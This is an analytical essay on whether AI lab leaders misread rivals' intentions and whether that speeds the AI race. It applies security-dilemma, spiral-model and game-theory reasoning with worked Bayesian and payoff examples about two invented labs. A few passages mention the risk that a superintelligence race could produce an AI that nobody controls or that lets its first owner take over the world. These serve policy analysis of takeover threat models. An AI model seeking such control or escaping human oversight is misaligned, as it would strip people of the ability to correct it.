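# Misperception of rivals' intentions among AI lab leaders and its effect on racing

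## The rival developers and what counts as misreading them

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The people who run these companies often explain their pace by pointing to a competitor, arguing that a lab that slowed down would only hand the lead to someone else. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a version of this argument in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories held that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

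The argument depends on what lab leaders believe about their rivals. That belief may well be accurate, but it may also be mistaken, as governments have often been about each other's weapons and plans. If it is mistaken, leaders are hurrying partly because of an error, and better information might lead them to slow down. Leaders who judge one another correctly, or who hurry because hurrying benefits them, would need something stronger, such as rules that bind everyone at once.

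### Who the rivals are

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the AI frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis leads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Amodei and Altman both argued for a slower pace in September 2026, though Umoh (2026) pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry accepting them.

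Meta, the owner of Facebook, is trying to join them. According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has staked more than $100 billion on the effort and has Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. In October 2026 Meta launched a family of models that it says can compete at the frontier (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

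SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 at a combined valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that its products would be branded SpaceXAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). Many sources still use "xAI". The same announcement said that Anthropic would rent Musk's Colossus 1 supercomputer, which is a surprising deal if the labs are racing. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026), a Chinese article on Musk's changing view of Anthropic.

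China's list of developers is longer. The best known abroad are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) covers their founders, Liang Wenfeng, Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie. Gul calls these three companies minor players compared with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others that maintain their own models. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese developers are also building much larger models despite American restrictions. Rivals finance each other in China too. Tencent is backing a DeepSeek funding round of at least $12 billion, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

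The Chinese field is so broad that an American executive who follows three Chinese companies closely could be right about all of them and still misjudge the field as a whole. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the model business in June 2026, and by the end of that month its model was among the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul adds that Meituan trained the model without any Nvidia hardware.

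### What racing means

Racing means developing or releasing AI sooner, or with less safety work, than a lab would choose if it did not expect rivals to get there first. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done without that expectation, so speed alone does not prove racing. A company with no competitors might still rush to please investors or because its leaders think the technology will cure diseases.

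Earlier and more frequent releases are the most visible form of racing. In late June 2026 Musk vowed to release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, and 新智元 presents the vow as an attempt to catch up. Another form is larger training runs, along with the computers they need. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg described Meta's decision to spend $100 billion or $200 billion and recalled of that time: "We haven't seen the models yet." That is a lot to commit before seeing the models, but a monopolist that expected AI to be profitable might do the same.

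Shortened testing would be the most worrying form, but outsiders have the least evidence about it because labs test their models in private. The nearest public sign is a change in the labs' safety pledges. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they came near certain red lines. A company that drops such a pledge may still run all its tests, but it has one less reason to stop.

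Rival developers may also be pursuing different goals. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several: artificial general intelligence, AI that improves itself, talented staff, the best models, or merely the best test scores. A leader who thinks a rival is pursuing self-improving AI, when the rival wants to sell a good coding assistant, has misread what the rival is competing for, even without misreading any particular move.

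### Four things a leader can be wrong about

Studies of war have long separated errors about what an adversary can do from errors about what it wants. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, treats them separately because they lead to war in different ways. For AI developers, it helps to add two more kinds of error: misjudging how much a rival cares about safety and misjudging how that rival sees one's own lab. Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, can illustrate all four.

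The simplest thing to misread is a rival's capability. Alder's chief executive believes that Birch is weeks away from finishing a much stronger model, and therefore cuts Alder's testing from ten weeks to four. In fact, Birch's training run failed in the autumn and Birch has not restarted it.

Intentions cover a rival's goals and what it would do to reach them. Suppose an AI lab, Birch, buys an enormous data centre. The leaders of a rival lab, Alder, conclude that Birch will release its next model the day it is ready, whatever anyone else does. In fact, Birch's board has resolved to match any delay Alder announces, and it wants the computers to serve existing customers. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that one can misjudge a rival's motives, or judge the motives correctly and misjudge the situation the rival faces, and that it is often hard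 to tell afterwards which happened. When a rival's action is an unpleasant surprise, leaders usually blame its motives. Birch might release early because its lenders insist on it, and Alder would attribute the release to ambition.

A belief about a rival's care for safety is a belief about how well the rival tests and controls what it builds. Believing that a rival is careless can justify racing even to a leader who dislikes it, because the leader may think the world is better off if a careful company arrives first. Alder's safety chief notices that Birch publishes nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities, infers that Birch runs none, and drops her objection to an early release. Birch does run the tests, but it keeps the results secret to avoid helping attackers.

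Real outsiders face the same difficulty. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers graded nine companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral an F. The reviewers worked largely from public material and a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those four companies also had the lowest scores, which may reflect carelessness or only silence, and readers cannot fully tell which from the grades.

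Of the things a lab can misread about a rival, the rival's view of the lab itself is the easiest to overlook. A belief about what the rival believes is called a second-order belief. Suppose Alder doubles its computing budget and assumes that Birch will see a cautious company trying not to fall behind. Birch instead sees a bid for dominance and speeds up. Alder is sure that Birch has nothing to fear from it, so it can explain the speed-up only as aggression. In the spiral model, errors of this kind lead two sides that mainly want safety to fear each other because of the steps each takes to protect itself.

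All four errors can also make a rival seem less threatening than it is. Alder might mistakenly think Birch is weak, patient, careful and friendly.

### Why intentions are harder to check than capabilities

Outsiders can partly check a rival's capabilities, because anyone can question a released model and data centres are hard to hide. But a lab can keep its best model to itself, and software gives inspectors less to count than missiles do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist. Still, a false claim about a model tends to be exposed eventually, when somebody tries to use the model.

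Jervis observes that war eventually reveals the military balance, but that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even afterwards, with all the records open. One reason is that the same act can serve opposite purposes. A lab buys chips whether it means to dominate or to keep up. Intentions also change, sometimes in response to what the other side does. The intention that matters most in a race is what Birch would do if Alder held back, and Alder can learn very little about that from Birch's behaviour while Alder is running at full speed.

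Governments have tried asking rivals what they intend. The British discussed asking Hitler, and the United States asked Stalin after the Second World War, but an aggressor and a peaceful rival would give the same answer. Intercepting private communications would be better. Jervis cites a historian's view that even the most anti-Russian member of Benjamin Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured by reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But a government that knew its telegrams were being read could write them for the eavesdropper, and they would no longer be evidence of its intentions.

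Anthropic's contract for rented computers shows the difference between knowing what a rival can do and knowing what he intends. Anyone can see from the notice period in the terms that Musk can end the contract, but not whether he would do so to hurt a competitor. "That's not my style," Musk wrote in July 2026, in a post quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). Anthropic's leaders may or may not believe him, but they cannot test his claim without risking that he ends the contract.

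### A test for misperception

Because it is so easy to call a rival's fears mistaken, the charge needs evidence on four points:

1. A record shows what the leader believed about the rival.
2. Evidence shows that the belief was false when the leader held it.
3. Evidence shows that the leader could have had better information.
4. The belief changed a decision.

Judging whether a lab leader misread a rival first requires a record of what the leader believed, and public speeches are a poor one. Jervis notes that it is hard to separate a statesman's real beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds. He also notes that some people have no clear view until they have acted, and then adopt one that fits the action. A private message written before the decision is therefore better evidence than an interview given after it.

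Whether a belief about a rival is a misperception depends on what was true when the belief was held. Levy's article excludes wrong forecasts from misperception because the future does not yet exist to be perceived, whereas Jervis uses the word broadly enough to include miscalculated consequences. The narrower usage suits AI better, since nearly every statement about AI is partly a forecast and the broader usage would count almost everyone as misperceiving. Judging a belief by the facts at the time also avoids a mistake that Levy describes. If Alder wrongly thinks Birch is hostile and arms itself, Birch may become hostile in response, and Alder's original error will look like foresight. The analyst has to ask what was true of Birch before Alder acted.

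Requiring that better information was available separates bad judgements from reasonable ones that turned out to be wrong. Many scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany was building its own. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judges that the scientists were "surely right" to press ahead that year, given how little they knew. Their belief was false and had enormous consequences, but calling it a misperception in the strict sense would require showing that someone could have learned the truth in time. A correct belief, likewise, may not reflect better judgement. Robert Vansittart, a senior British official, was right about Hitler early on, but Jervis doubts that he had better reasoning or evidence than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

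Most claims will probably fail on the last point, that the misperception changed the outcome. Britain and France misread Hitler badly, but Jervis thinks that reading him correctly would have brought war sooner and on better terms for them, rather than prevented it. By contrast, he thinks the leaders of 1914, who expected a short war, might well have held back if they had foreseen four years of fighting. Levy also warns that a mistaken fear and a hasty act may share a cause. For example, a shortage of money could lead a lab both to fear its competitor and to rush its product, and the fear would then not explain the rush.

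The test can be applied to Musk's view of Anthropic. In September 2025 he wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said he had been "clearly wrong" and called the company the leader in AI. Most cases lack such a record of both the belief and the admission that it was wrong. But the belief was a forecast of Anthropic's prospects rather than a view of its intentions, and Musk stated it in public about a competitor. By the time he took it back, that competitor was paying his company more than a billion dollars a month. No document ties the belief to any decision at xAI, and if it had an effect, it would probably have made him hurry less. The episode is therefore very weak evidence that misperception speeds up the race.

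### Three situations that resemble misperception

A real conflict of aims can produce the same pattern of mounting suspicion. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, and each often misjudged the other. Jervis argues that the quarrel nonetheless "revealed rather than created" incompatible goals: Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it. If Alder and Birch each want to be the one company that controls the most powerful AI, each is right to fear the other, and a frank conversation would confirm their fears.

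Bad luck can also make a sound judgement look foolish. If a leader makes ten independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be wrong (1 − 0.9¹⁰). So if Alder's chief executive thought it 70% likely that Birch would release within three months, and Birch did not, we can infer almost nothing about the quality of that estimate. We would need a long run of estimates to judge how good a leader's estimates are, and AI leaders rarely write theirs down.

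Deliberate exaggeration, a form of what scholars call threat inflation, is the hardest explanation to rule out. A chief executive who wants a subsidy, lighter regulation or another funding round has good reason to describe a rival as closer and more ruthless than he thinks it is. He hasn't misread the rival, though the officials and investors who believe him may have. Outsiders can detect the exaggeration only when internal messages come out and show that he told his own staff something different.

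## International-relations theory: how two cautious sides can come to fear each other

A chief executive might knowingly exaggerate the threat from a rival. Scholars of international relations have paid more attention to sincere mistakes, in which leaders misread each other and end up in arms races that none of them wanted. These scholars built their theories for states, which have no court or police force above them, so not everything in the theories applies to companies.

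### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A country that fears attack arms itself, and its neighbours arm too because they cannot be sure that its weapons are only for protection. All of them end up poorer and no safer. The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem in 1951 and blamed a failure of imagination. Each government knows that it means no harm but forgets that the other government cannot know this. Robert Jervis developed both ideas in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked why the dilemma is more severe in some periods than in others.

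Jervis contrasts relations between states with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming law-abiding neighbors. Britain had no such option between the wars. It needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy large enough to do that could also threaten any other country with a coast or colonies. Ramsay MacDonald may have been sincere when he told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but the British navy could threaten Japan whatever Britain intended.

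This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Van Evera points out in *Three Types of Spirals* that some governments take such steps knowingly. Even a government that trusts its neighbour today has to consider who might be in office there in ten years. Similarly, if Birch promises to match any delay by Alder, the promise may hold only until Birch's chief executive leaves.

Jervis's explanation for the variation begins with whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take the other side's territory than to hold one's own. Where defence is stronger, a country can offset a rival's new forces with a smaller addition of its own, so each round of arming is smaller than the last and the race dies down. Where attack is stronger, small additions are not enough, and in a crisis it pays to strike first. It also matters whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from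 offensive ones. A fort cannot invade anybody, but a tank can lead an invasion or stop one. Combining these two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones | Doubly dangerous: cautious states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma exists, but cautious states can often all be safe at once |
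| Outsiders can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; cautious states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right corner. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, largely because its leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected attack to win again, although trenches and machine guns had made defence far stronger. This misjudgment of weapons could have helped start a war even between governments that understood each other's intentions perfectly.

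A lab would make the equivalent error by overestimating the value of a lead. If the first company to build self-improving AI could keep its lead for good, waiting would be ruinous, as it is when attack has the advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers think whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability would be able to take over the world, while others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. A leader's answer to this unsettled question may affect his pace more than his opinion of any particular rival does.

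Defensive AI looks very hard to tell apart from offensive AI, a problem Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Civilian and military AI often work identically, so inspectors could distinguish them only by examining a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware.

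### How a spiral works

The spiral model adds a psychological error to the security dilemma. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Jervis's 1976 book, describes the steps. A government does something threatening but underestimates how threatening it is, because it thinks well of itself. It believes the other side's behaviour left it no choice, and it assumes the other side knows this. (Psychologists have run experiments on how people explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's by character.) When the other side responds in kind, the government sees unprovoked malice, decides its first step was too mild and takes a harsher one. Two countries with only minor disagreements can reach the edge of war this way.

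Jervis found an unusually clear example in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty threatened only armed aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened should recall the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By that reasoning, any Soviet protest would count as an admission of aggressive intent. Acheson may have been right about Stalin, but he would have reached the same conclusion about a Soviet government that was only frightened.

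Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, made a subtler version of the mistake. He told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. That was true, but the Royal Navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, and the Germans knew it. Grey was thinking only of invasion, the harm Britain itself feared. Similarly, Alder might think Birch has no reason to fear it because it publishes all its safety tests, forgetting that it has just hired a third of Birch's engineers.

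The MIT OpenCourseWare notes also give explanations that depend less on the psychology of individual leaders. Patriotic schoolbooks leave out the harm a country has done to others, so its citizens cannot see why anyone would fear it. Governments also tend to expect threats to make others give in, but threats often make them resist.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much it matters to forget a rival's fear. Suppose Alder's chief executive gives a probability of 0.7 to Birch being merely fearful and 0.3 to its being ambitious. He then learns that Birch is building up, say by ordering a huge number of chips. A fearful Birch would do that with probability 0.6, because it is afraid of Alder, and an ambitious Birch with probability 0.9. The probability that Birch is merely fearful becomes:

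(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.42 / 0.69 ≈ 0.61

Now suppose he forgets that Birch fears Alder. He cannot see why a harmless company would want so many chips, so he puts 0.1 in place of 0.6:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21

He started with the same opinion of Birch and heard the same news, but he now thinks Birch is probably dangerous. His mistake is in a second-order belief. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) likewise separates uncertainty about an adversary's beliefs from uncertainty about its preferences.

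The mistake also grows with each order. If Birch places a second order, and it counts as fresh evidence, the careful observer's trust falls to 0.51 and the forgetful one's to 0.03. The careful observer trusts Birch less after every order even though he reasons correctly. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) reaches the same conclusion with a formal model of an arms race, in which build-ups give even unbiased rivals reason for fear. Growing suspicion between labs is therefore not in itself evidence of misperception.

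Restraint would change the careful observer's estimate more than a build-up does. If Birch had ordered no chips, the observer's probability that Birch is cautious would have risen from 0.7 to 0.90, because an ambitious company would rarely hold back. These results depend on the invented numbers. If nearly every company buys all the chips it can get, cautious and ambitious companies might both build up with probability close to 1, and Alder would learn almost nothing from an order.

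### The deterrence model

An observer can also be too quick to attribute a buildup to fear. If he thinks a fearful Birch is as likely to build up as an ambitious one, with a probability of 0.9 in either case, his estimate will stay at 0.7 however much Birch builds. In Jervis's account, British leaders in the 1930s made roughly this mistake. Their view of how the First World War had started predisposed them to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances, and they treated an aggressor as though he were insecure.

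In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions to calm the other, which takes them as a sign of weakness and demands more. When the first side finally threatens to resist, the other no longer believes it and goes too far. Conciliation follows from the spiral model and firmness from the deterrence model, and either can make matters worse if a side misjudges which model applies.

Outward behaviour seldom shows whether mutual fear caused a rivalry. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis therefore describes what historians should find in the archives if it did. Leaders would see their own acts as defensive, regret the hostility and welcome ways to reduce it, but fear of being exploited by the other side would keep them from a settlement. They would not seize chances to expand unless they thought their safety required it.

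Jervis finds only part of this pattern in the Cold War records. From the mid-1960s, fear of inferiority drove both governments' nuclear build-ups more than hope of gain did, and greater empathy might have slowed them. But Soviet leaders also wanted and expected communism to spread, and American leaders did not think they could be safe beside a strong Soviet Union. Jervis calls a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would settle for safety but no arrangement can make both safe. Two AI labs would be in that position if each felt safe only when ahead of the other.

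Charles Glaser and other scholars argue that a state can also show that it wants only safety by passing up easy expansion or investing mainly in defensive arms, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. These choices are informative because an expansionist would lose more by making them. By the same reasoning, if Birch held back a finished model while Alder was recovering from a security breach, Alder would learn more about Birch's aims than it would from a year in which Birch had nothing to release.

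A leader who cannot tell which model applies can at least ask what a concession would risk. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because it will assume that others know it too and will take the concession as a sign of weakness. They are also dangerous when they make the rival stronger. Alder would be much safer giving Birch a method for testing AI models than giving up its own place in the queue for chips.

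### Why rivals cannot simply ask

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why even rational leaders don't clear up each other's ignorance by telling the truth. War is wasteful, so some settlement should usually exist that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon imagines two states dividing $100, each of which would lose $20 by going to war. If each is certain it would win, neither will accept less than $80, so no division can satisfy both. They can't both be right, and they could discover this by comparing what they know. But a state that admits weakness gets worse terms, and one that reveals its plans may lose the benefit of surprise.

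A rival therefore has almost no reason to believe an announcement unless making it or backing down from it would hurt whoever made it. If Alder would postpone a release on hearing that Birch had a better model ready, Birch would claim to have one whether or not it did. Governments make their statements more credible by mobilising troops, signing alliances or committing themselves in public, so that backing down would hurt them at home. Fearon's argument also makes misperception harder to prove, since a leader who ignores a rival's sincere reassurance may have lacked the information to tell that it was sincere.

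In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AI matches human abilities, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. She may be right about the uncertainty, but her argument depends on rivals being open with one another while they race, and Fearon gives strong reasons to expect the opposite.

### Reassurance by costly signals

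Andrew Kydd also worked out how a peaceful state could prove that it is peaceful. It needs a costly signal, an act that a party with other intentions would find too expensive to copy. Yoder and Haynes describe his model as a game of two rounds, in each of which both players choose whether to cooperate. A peaceful player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the partner exploits it. A hostile player differs only in getting 2 for exploiting its partner and 1 for mutual cooperation. (Two peaceful players are in a trust dilemma, and two hostile ones are in a prisoner's dilemma.)

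In a single round, a peaceful player should cooperate if it puts the probability that the other is peaceful above 0.5. The careful observer, who puts that probability at 0.61 for Birch, would still cooperate, but the forgetful one, who puts it at 0.21, would not. If Alder and Birch both preferred mutual restraint, Alder's mistake about Birch's fears would be enough to prevent it.

Kydd's solution is to start with a smaller step. It must be valuable enough that a hostile player would rather take the gain than pretend to be friendly, but not so valuable that a peaceful player won't risk it. With the payoffs above and a trust of 0.2, the first round must be worth between 40% and about 67% of the second. With a trust of 0.1, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Kydd concludes that a suitable step always exists, however deep the mistrust. The arithmetic supports this, but real negotiators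 would struggle to find a step within such a narrow range, especially if they disagreed about what it was worth.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory experiment. Medium-sized steps worked best, as Kydd predicted, but players cooperated much less often than in the model, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. This gives some support to offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other. Kydd found signals that ought to work, so their argument is logically flawed, but it may describe fairly well how frightened people behave.

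Publishing a statement about the importance of safety is so easy that a reckless company would do it too. Stopping all training for a year would be convincing, but it might bankrupt the company. Delaying one finished model for several weeks, and letting outsiders confirm that it was finished, seems closer to the medium-sized step Kydd had in mind.

### Where exaggerated threats come from

One side can also fear the other more than the evidence warrants, without any spiral. Scholars who study threat inflation offer three main explanations: honest error, bureaucratic interest and deliberate exaggeration to win support.

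Secrecy and too little dissent can be enough to cause an honest error about a rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames both for the "missile gap", the mistaken belief among leading American experts in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Army and Navy had doubts, but officials sidelined them and kept better information secret for years.

Organisations can inflate a threat without lying by choosing which options to show ministers. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did. It recommended building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the option of neither side building. Executives leave out the same option when they say that if they do not build a technology, someone else will. Organisations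 can also go unchallenged. According to Jervis's study of the Cold War, the Soviet army kept its offensive posture in Europe, even though it harmed the country, partly because few civilian leaders knew much about it and Leonid Brezhnev avoided confronting the military.

People who argue that leaders deliberately promote threats they do not believe in often point to how implausible those threats are. The domino theory held that if one country fell to communism, others would follow. Critics of American foreign policy found this so implausible that they took it for a cover for exploiting poorer countries. Jervis replies that the United States spent far more on Vietnam than the country could have been worth to an exploiter. People seldom spend so much acting on warnings they do not believe. This test works badly for AI companies, because their chips could earn money even if the threat were imaginary.

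Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's call in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He could have written that because he judged China correctly, overrated it or wanted help from Washington. Glaser avoids the question of motive with the term "suboptimal arming", which covers any build-up that is a poor match for a state's security environment, whether its leaders were mistaken or dishonest.

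### From states to companies

Labs are subject to governments, whereas the theory started from states that have no authority above them. Two companies in the same country can sign a contract, and either can sue if the other breaks it. However, courts enforce only lawful agreements, and competition law may stop rivals from agreeing to slow down together. The theory fits relations between an American lab and a Chinese one much better, because there is no court that both would reliably obey.

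Shared investors should also ease the dilemma. Jervis observes that a state will welcome another's growing strength if it sees the other as an ally, and a company that owns part of a competitor has a similar reason to welcome the competitor's growth. But he warns against expecting too much from economic ties. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two went to war.

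Engineers who move between labs carry knowledge that governments can usually get only from spies and defectors. That knowledge probably corrects errors about a rival's capabilities better than errors about its intentions. An engineer knows how the last training run went, but may have no idea what the chief executive would do in a crisis. Some engineers also leave in anger and may give their new colleagues an unfair account of the old company.

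One lab also cannot conquer another, which matters because Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. States that can survive a setback can afford to wait and see, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". Companies can absorb less damage. A start-up that depends on its investors' confidence might not survive a year in second place, whereas Google could lose the lead and still have its search business. Jervis similarly notes that after the Napoleonic Wars Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, could not. If he is right, the independent labs should be quicker than Google to see threats.

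The difference between firms and states shrinks further if leaders think that losing would mean more than going out of business. Supporters of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", while opponents thought America's margin was large enough to keep it safe anyway. A chief executive who expects AI to give its first owner control of the world will feel as exposed as those supporters did, whatever protection the courts offer.

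The spiral model's assumption about aims fits AI labs least well. The model assumes that both sides mainly want to keep what they have, but companies want to grow, often at a competitor's expense, so two labs could race hard without misreading each other. A spiral can explain only the racing that both labs would give up if each trusted the other to do the same. Cuts to testing are the most likely example, and Miles Brundage argues in the Kreps and colleagues collection that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

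The parts of the theory about information carry over best from states to AI labs. Bayes' rule applies to any observer who has to guess a rival's motives, and labs have at least as much reason to bluff as governments do, since they also have to impress investors and recruits. Costly signals may even work better for companies, because a lab can sign a contract that penalizes it for breaking its word, which a sovereign state cannot easily do.

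## Mathematical models of AI races and the effect of wrong beliefs

A lab leader can be badly wrong about a rival and still make the same decision he would have made with correct beliefs. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when an error matters. Much depends on how well a lab would do by racing while its rival held back.

### When a wrong belief changes a decision

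Suppose Alder and Birch must each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is how good the result is for Alder, and the second is how good it is for Birch.

| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both labs like mutual restraint best, and each does worst by holding back alone, so they are in a trust dilemma. If Alder's chief executive gives a probability of p to Birch holding back, his two options are worth, on average:

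- restraint: 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p
- racing: 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = p + 2

If p is the probability that Birch holds back, restraint is worth 4p to the other lab's leader and racing is worth p + 2, so restraint is better when p is above 2/3. Suppose p is 0.8 but he believes it is 0.5. He values restraint at 2 and racing at 2.5, so he races. At the true probability, restraint was worth 3.2 and racing only 2.8. If Birch did hold back, it gets 0 instead of the 4 it would have received had he also held back.

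The size of an error matters less than whether the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An executive who believes 0.1 when the truth is 0.6 makes a large error, but he would race either way. An overestimate can also hurt Alder. If he believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.5, he holds back even though racing would have served Alder better.

Birch makes the same calculation, and will hold back only if it thinks the probability that Alder will hold back is above 2/3. Alder's second-order beliefs, meaning its beliefs about what Birch believes, therefore matter too. Two labs that both prefer restraint may both race because each thinks the other distrusts it.

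If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because many customers would switch to the only new model on the market, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2. This is greater than 4p for every possible p.

| Alder's belief that Birch will restrain | Value of restraint | Value of racing, if racing alone pays 3 | Value of racing, if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
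| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

With the higher payoff, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Alder does better by racing even if it is certain that Birch will hold back, so no information about Birch's plans would slow it down. Between these two cases, the threshold rises with T, the payoff from racing alone. Alder does better by holding back only if p is above 2/(6 − T), so a payoff of 3.5 already requires a p above 0.8. Commercial rewards can therefore lead labs to race even when their leaders read each other's intentions perfectly.

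A leader can also misjudge a rival's payoffs. If Alder's payoff for racing alone is 3 but it thinks Birch's is 5, it will expect Birch to race whatever Alder does, and will race too. If Alder is wrong, it races because it misperceived Birch's intentions. But if Birch's payoff really is 5, Alder is right to race, even though it would rather both labs held back.

### Which game the AI race is

Writers who have modelled the AI race disagree about which of these games it is. Most of them are writing about governments, usually those of the United States and China.

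Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions, made by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. Under these assumptions, they argue, a race could provoke a preventive attack, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

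In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their printed table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and restraint alone, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. But the threshold is low because they value mutual restraint so much more than mutual racing, and a government that thinks superintelligence will be easy to control would not accept that gap.

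In another of their examples, the decision depends on a belief about the rival. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If the true chance that China would build were 5%, the United States would be accepting a 10% risk of catastrophe to avoid a 5% one.

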